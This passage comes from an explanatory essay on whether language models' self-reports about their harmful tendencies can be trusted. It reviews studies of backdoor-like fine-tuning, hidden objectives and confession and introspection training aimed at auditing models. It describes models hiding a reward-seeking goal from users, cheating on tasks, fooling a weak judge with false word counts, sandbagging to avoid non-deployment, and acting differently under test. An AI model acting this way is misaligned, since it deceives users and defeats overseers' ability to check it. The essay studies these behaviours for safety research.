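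Repeating a question also shows only that the answer to that question is stable. On other question formats, the same Qwen models rated themselves as clearly more misaligned than the original Qwen did. In the therapy experiment, anxiety scores were in the moderate or severe range in 24 of the 25 sessions with a cognitive therapist and in none of the 25 with a neutral interviewer. In both cases, the answers changed with the framing but were predictable once one knew it.

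People can be predictable in this way too. A man may always be rude to waiters and charming to his boss. But he can remember both, and if somebody points out the contrast, he may feel he has to explain it. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones has no such occasion to reconcile its different accounts of itself.

An unstable self-description also doesn't imply unstable behavior. On the implicit bias task in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the models stereotyped to almost the same degree whichever policy the questions had led them to endorse. A model could describe itself differently to every interviewer and still have a steady harmful tendency, which researchers could measure from its answers to other prompts.

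### Whose tendency is it?

When a patient says "I am not violent", "I" clearly refers to the patient. A model's "I" could refer to the weights, the persona active at the time, or whatever is producing the answers in a single conversation, and an answer that is true of one can be false of another.

Evans described to Qureshi a model that his team had fine-tuned on recipes. Most were normal, but those for fish and seafood contained poisonous or harmful ingredients. When asked how to make money quickly, the model sensibly suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. If, in an ordinary chat about gardening, someone asked this model whether it gives harmful advice and it said no, the answer would be true of the conversation, and probably of the persona that is active when nobody mentions the sea, but false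 of the weights, which will produce harmful advice when the topic comes up.

A model that behaves harmfully only under certain prompts, and denies it under others, resembles a man who is violent only when drunk and says when sober that he is not violent. His family would not accept that answer, because he will be drunk again. Developers have the same reason to care about the weights, which serve every user, including those whose prompts trigger the harmful behavior. Researchers measure harm across many prompts, so their figure describes the weights under a range of conditions, while the self-report comes from one persona in one conversation. Some of the reporting gap may therefore arise because the two figures describe different things, and poor insight would be the wrong explanation for that part.

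If the persona selection model is right, the persona usually both speaks and produces the conduct, which limits this problem. Evans's current guess is similar, according to the published summary of Qureshi's interview. He thinks most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through personas, without a hidden alien agent underneath. But reward hacking may be an exception, because the drive to earn reward in training may remain partly separate from the assistant persona.

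In that case, "I would never cheat" could be a fair description of the assistant character but a false one of the system users rely on. This idea fits o3's behaviour on one task, where it cheated almost as often when told not to. It also fits Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that detailed personas made models' self-reports more consistent without making their behaviour match those reports.

Other evidence suggests that reward hacking can become part of the persona. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, as one would expect if the training had changed its character. Evans gave Qureshi an example of such a model being asked about its goals. It wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that humans would not be happy with this, then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Because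 this character described itself in private as pursuing reward, its answer to the user looks like concealment. With o3, it is harder to tell whether the persona was hiding the cheating, was inconsistent, or had no access to whatever was driving it.

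## Checking and improving what models report

When clinicians doubt a patient's account, they ask someone who knows the patient. No one knows a language model that well, because each user sees only a tiny fraction of its conversations. But researchers can test the same model thousands of times, compare it with the version before fine-tuning, and examine its internal activity. They can also train models to give better reports, but they then need one of these other methods to check whether the training worked.

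### Behavioural tests in place of informants

Repeated testing can reveal behaviour that a relative would probably never see. If a model behaves harmfully in one of every 1,000 conversations, 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 3,000 trials reveal no harmful behaviour, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a product with a million conversations a day could still have hundreds of harmful conversations daily.

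The more serious limitation is that tests cover only the situations researchers think of. Informants have the same problem, since a man's wife may never see how he treats his staff. A model that gives harmful answers only when a prompt looks like a coding task will pass any test without such prompts. Models may also behave better than usual when they recognise a test.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original shows what the fine-tuning changed, whether or not anybody intended the change. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, did this for 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, which they downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They gave each version 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks in 13 categories, including violence, cyberattacks and fraud. A judge model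 scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request, from 1 to 5. The shift in each category is then:

shift = fine-tuned model's average score − original model's average score

A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service conversations could find out this way that the model has become more willing to help with fraud. But finding no shift would not prove the model is safe, because the original model may have had the same fault.

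Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes using one model as a kind of informant about another. His organisation, Transluce, plans to train this second model on a large collection of experiments on one "subject" model. People could then ask the second model about the subject model, for instance whether it has an objective it would not disclose. Researchers would have to check the second model's answers too.

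### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to do this. One copy writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both get more reward for a closer reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

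Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test but did not say so, which a self-report would have left out. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could be plausible but wrong, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

Such readings matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer, one of the main ways to detect concealment, will become less useful.

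Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, an internal reading that contradicts a self-report is a good reason to run more tests, but it does not prove that the self-report is false.

### Training models to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested whether a model that learns to admit factual mistakes will also admit to hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant answers correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They call this method self-report fine-tuning.

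The researchers then gave the model long tasks with instructions that included a second objective and told the model to keep it secret. For example, while planning a day trip, the model had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked it to choose between a statement saying it had hidden goals and one saying it had none.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) with recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits):

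F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average, and it claimed to have a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued its hidden objectives about as often as before fine-tuning.

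Questions about harm worked least well. Some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves "harmful". If so, an auditor should ask about undisclosed goals without using the word "harm".

The low rate of false admissions counts against the possibility that the model has simply learned a script for confessing rather than gained insight. An experiment with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong also counts against it. When the training examples had the model call its own wrong answers false, its honesty mostly failed to carry over to hidden objectives. Much more of the honesty carried over when the examples had it call those answers true, as it apparently believed they were. The model seems to have learned to report what it represents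 as true, whether or not it is correct.

But that is not the same as insight into its own tendencies, because the model could read the hidden objective in its instructions. The fine-tuned model also detected hidden objectives nearly as well when it answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, though it recovered fewer details. Self-report fine-tuning therefore looks like a remedy for concealment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work for an objective that a model acquired in training and cannot put into words. Trying it on the inverted-persona Qwen models would be a good test.

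The method also has side effects. The model gave false answers to 39% of new factual questions like those in its training. It also followed its standing instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). This may explain some of the confessions, since secrecy was one of those instructions, although Li and colleagues doubt it was the main cause. Developers could avoid the side effects by using the fine-tuned copy only for audits.

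### Rewarding a separate confession

Training usually gives a model a single reward for an answer's correctness, helpfulness and safety, and sometimes an answer that only looks good gets a higher reward than an honest one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards honesty separately. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions that applied, judges whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the answer's reward.

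OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever the true length, which fooled the weak judge model that scored the answers. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted almost every failure. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model that has cheated can easily show how, while a convincing lie takes more work.

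Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. What an auditor needs is the share of violations that the model leaves out:

share of violations missed = 4.4% / share of answers with a violation

The model missed 8.8% of violations if half the answers contained one, and 44% if only one in ten did. OpenAI reports that the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, which suggests that the true miss rate is towards the lower end of this range.

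According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. If that is right, confession training removes most concealment, and the remaining misses are sincere errors. But researchers are least likely to recognise a miss when it is a successful lie. The argument from ease also applies better to admissions than to denials. A judge can verify an admission by checking the one fault it names, but it has to check the whole answer to verify "I followed every instruction". A model that learned which faults the judge overlooks could leave them out and still get the full reward.

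Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it admitted the fault clearly instead of saying it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

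The model can see its own answer when it writes its confession, so it could be reviewing the text as any careful reader would. Barak and colleagues leave open whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. If not, a second model could check the answer equally well, and the confession would not be evidence of insight. They also warn that a confession may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

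### Adapters that report what training changed

A conversation may give a model no evidence of a harmful tendency it acquired in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get models to report such tendencies. They fine-tuned several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter so that any version they attached it to would describe its own behaviour. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

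They then attached adapters trained in this way to models from earlier studies, which had acquired their behaviours through different kinds of training:

| Models tested | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour | An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time | 53% with the next best tool |
| A model trained to exploit flaws in how a reward model scores answers | Admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
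| Two models trained to underperform secretly | Claimed to underperform in 33.0% of answers | 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform |

The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, so 59% is less impressive than it looks. The second model never stated that the aim behind its 52 behaviours was to get high scores from the reward model. It was like a patient who recognises several symptoms but does not attribute them to a disorder.

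The adapter's main weakness is that it leads to false admissions. Shenoy and colleagues found that models with the adapter often claimed behaviours from its training examples that they did not have, especially when the adapter was applied to the original Llama. The reports also depended on the training mix, so the adapter partly teaches models what kinds of behaviour to report. When the mix included models with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, correct reports of one group of misaligned behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average.

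It can't only be doing that, because the same adapter draws different and often correct reports from different models. Much smaller adapters also worked fairly well, which suggests the information was already in the models and easy to bring out. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim this amounts to privileged access.

All these models had behaviours that somebody had planted, whereas a developer may be more worried about side effects that nobody planned. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained adapters on the shifts they had measured in the publicly shared models. The adapted model had to say whether fine-tuning had made it safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They also designed a new adapter that processes the original model's activity separately from the change that fine-tuning made to it. The table shows how often each method was right about fine-tuned models and harm categories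 that were both absent from training:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Simple classifier reading internal activity | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The adapter did better than always giving the most common answer on Qwen, but only barely on Gemma, and only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set. When the fine-tuned models were familiar and only the categories were new, the simple classifier did slightly better overall than the adapter. Unlike the classifier, the adapter can also describe a change in words, and its descriptions were better than the unaided models' descriptions. But a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning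 has made a model less safe should still measure the change directly.

### A test for insight

Researchers can tell insight from a script only when the two lead to different reports. Suppose fine-tuning has unintentionally led one model to recommend unproven supplements, while a similar model does not. The researchers give both models the same training in self-report, with no medical examples, and then ask both about their medical advice. A model following a script will give the same answer whether or not it has the tendency. If only the first model reports recommending supplements, and does so repeatedly, its report depends on something that differs between the two models.

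Even then, an outsider may be able to find out everything the model knows. In one earlier type of experiment, models seemed able to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity, but Singh and colleagues got equally good predictions from simple classifiers given only the input text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison for reports about disturbed internal activity, scoring a model's reports against a sham disturbance, a random disturbance of equal impact, an observer who sees only the model's text, and a classifier given the same internal activity. The supplement test needs similar comparisons.

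Another approach is to check whether a report and the behaviour it describes have the same internal cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden preferences about five features, including noise and price. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices and also asked it to state them. Early in training, its choices followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of .82), but its stated preferences only weakly matched its choices (.25). Later, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, although the researchers never trained the model to report preferences.

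Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported its preferences accurately and one that did not, and measured which of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models (an average similarity of 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). If a model had learned its reports as a script, separately from its behaviour, the patterns should overlap little. However, all the accurate models were built on a late stage of one training run and all the inaccurate ones on an early stage, so another difference between the stages might explain the result. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, and a model's own harmful tendencies may work differently.

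### What admissions and denials are worth

How much an admission reveals depends on how often models without the tendency also admit to it. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the tendency before anyone asks, *a* the rate of admission among models that have it, and *f* the rate among models that don't. Then:

P(tendency | admission) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5% of the models in an audit have the tendency. The table applies rates from two of the experiments, with the first row's rates estimated from the F1 score and the highest rate of false admissions:

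| Method | True admissions | False admissions | Probability after an admission | Probability after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report fine-tuning, hidden objective | 97% | 1% | 84% | 0.2% |
| Introspection adapter, underperformance | 33% | 15.8% | 10% | 4% |

These figures assume that each model answers once, and they apply only to the questions and models in those experiments. The first row concerns objectives that the model could read in its instructions. With the adapter, a single answer barely changes the probability in either direction, so an auditor would have to ask many times and compare how often the model makes admissions with how often similar models do.

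An admission is most useful when it names specific conduct. If a model says it recommends unproven supplements, a researcher can quickly test that. "I am misaligned" gives her much less to check, and a model may say it because it is playing a villain or because its training taught it to reverse its usual answers. Either kind of admission is a reason to test the model, and it is stronger evidence if the original model does not make it when asked the same question.

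A denial is reassuring only if models that have the tendency usually admit to it when asked in the same way. GPT-4.1 did not meet this condition before self-report fine-tuning, because it denied having a hidden objective every time it had one. Most ordinary models have learned to describe themselves as safe, and many would do so whether or not it was true. A denial is no reason to skip any test unless the developer has tried the question on models known to have the tendency.
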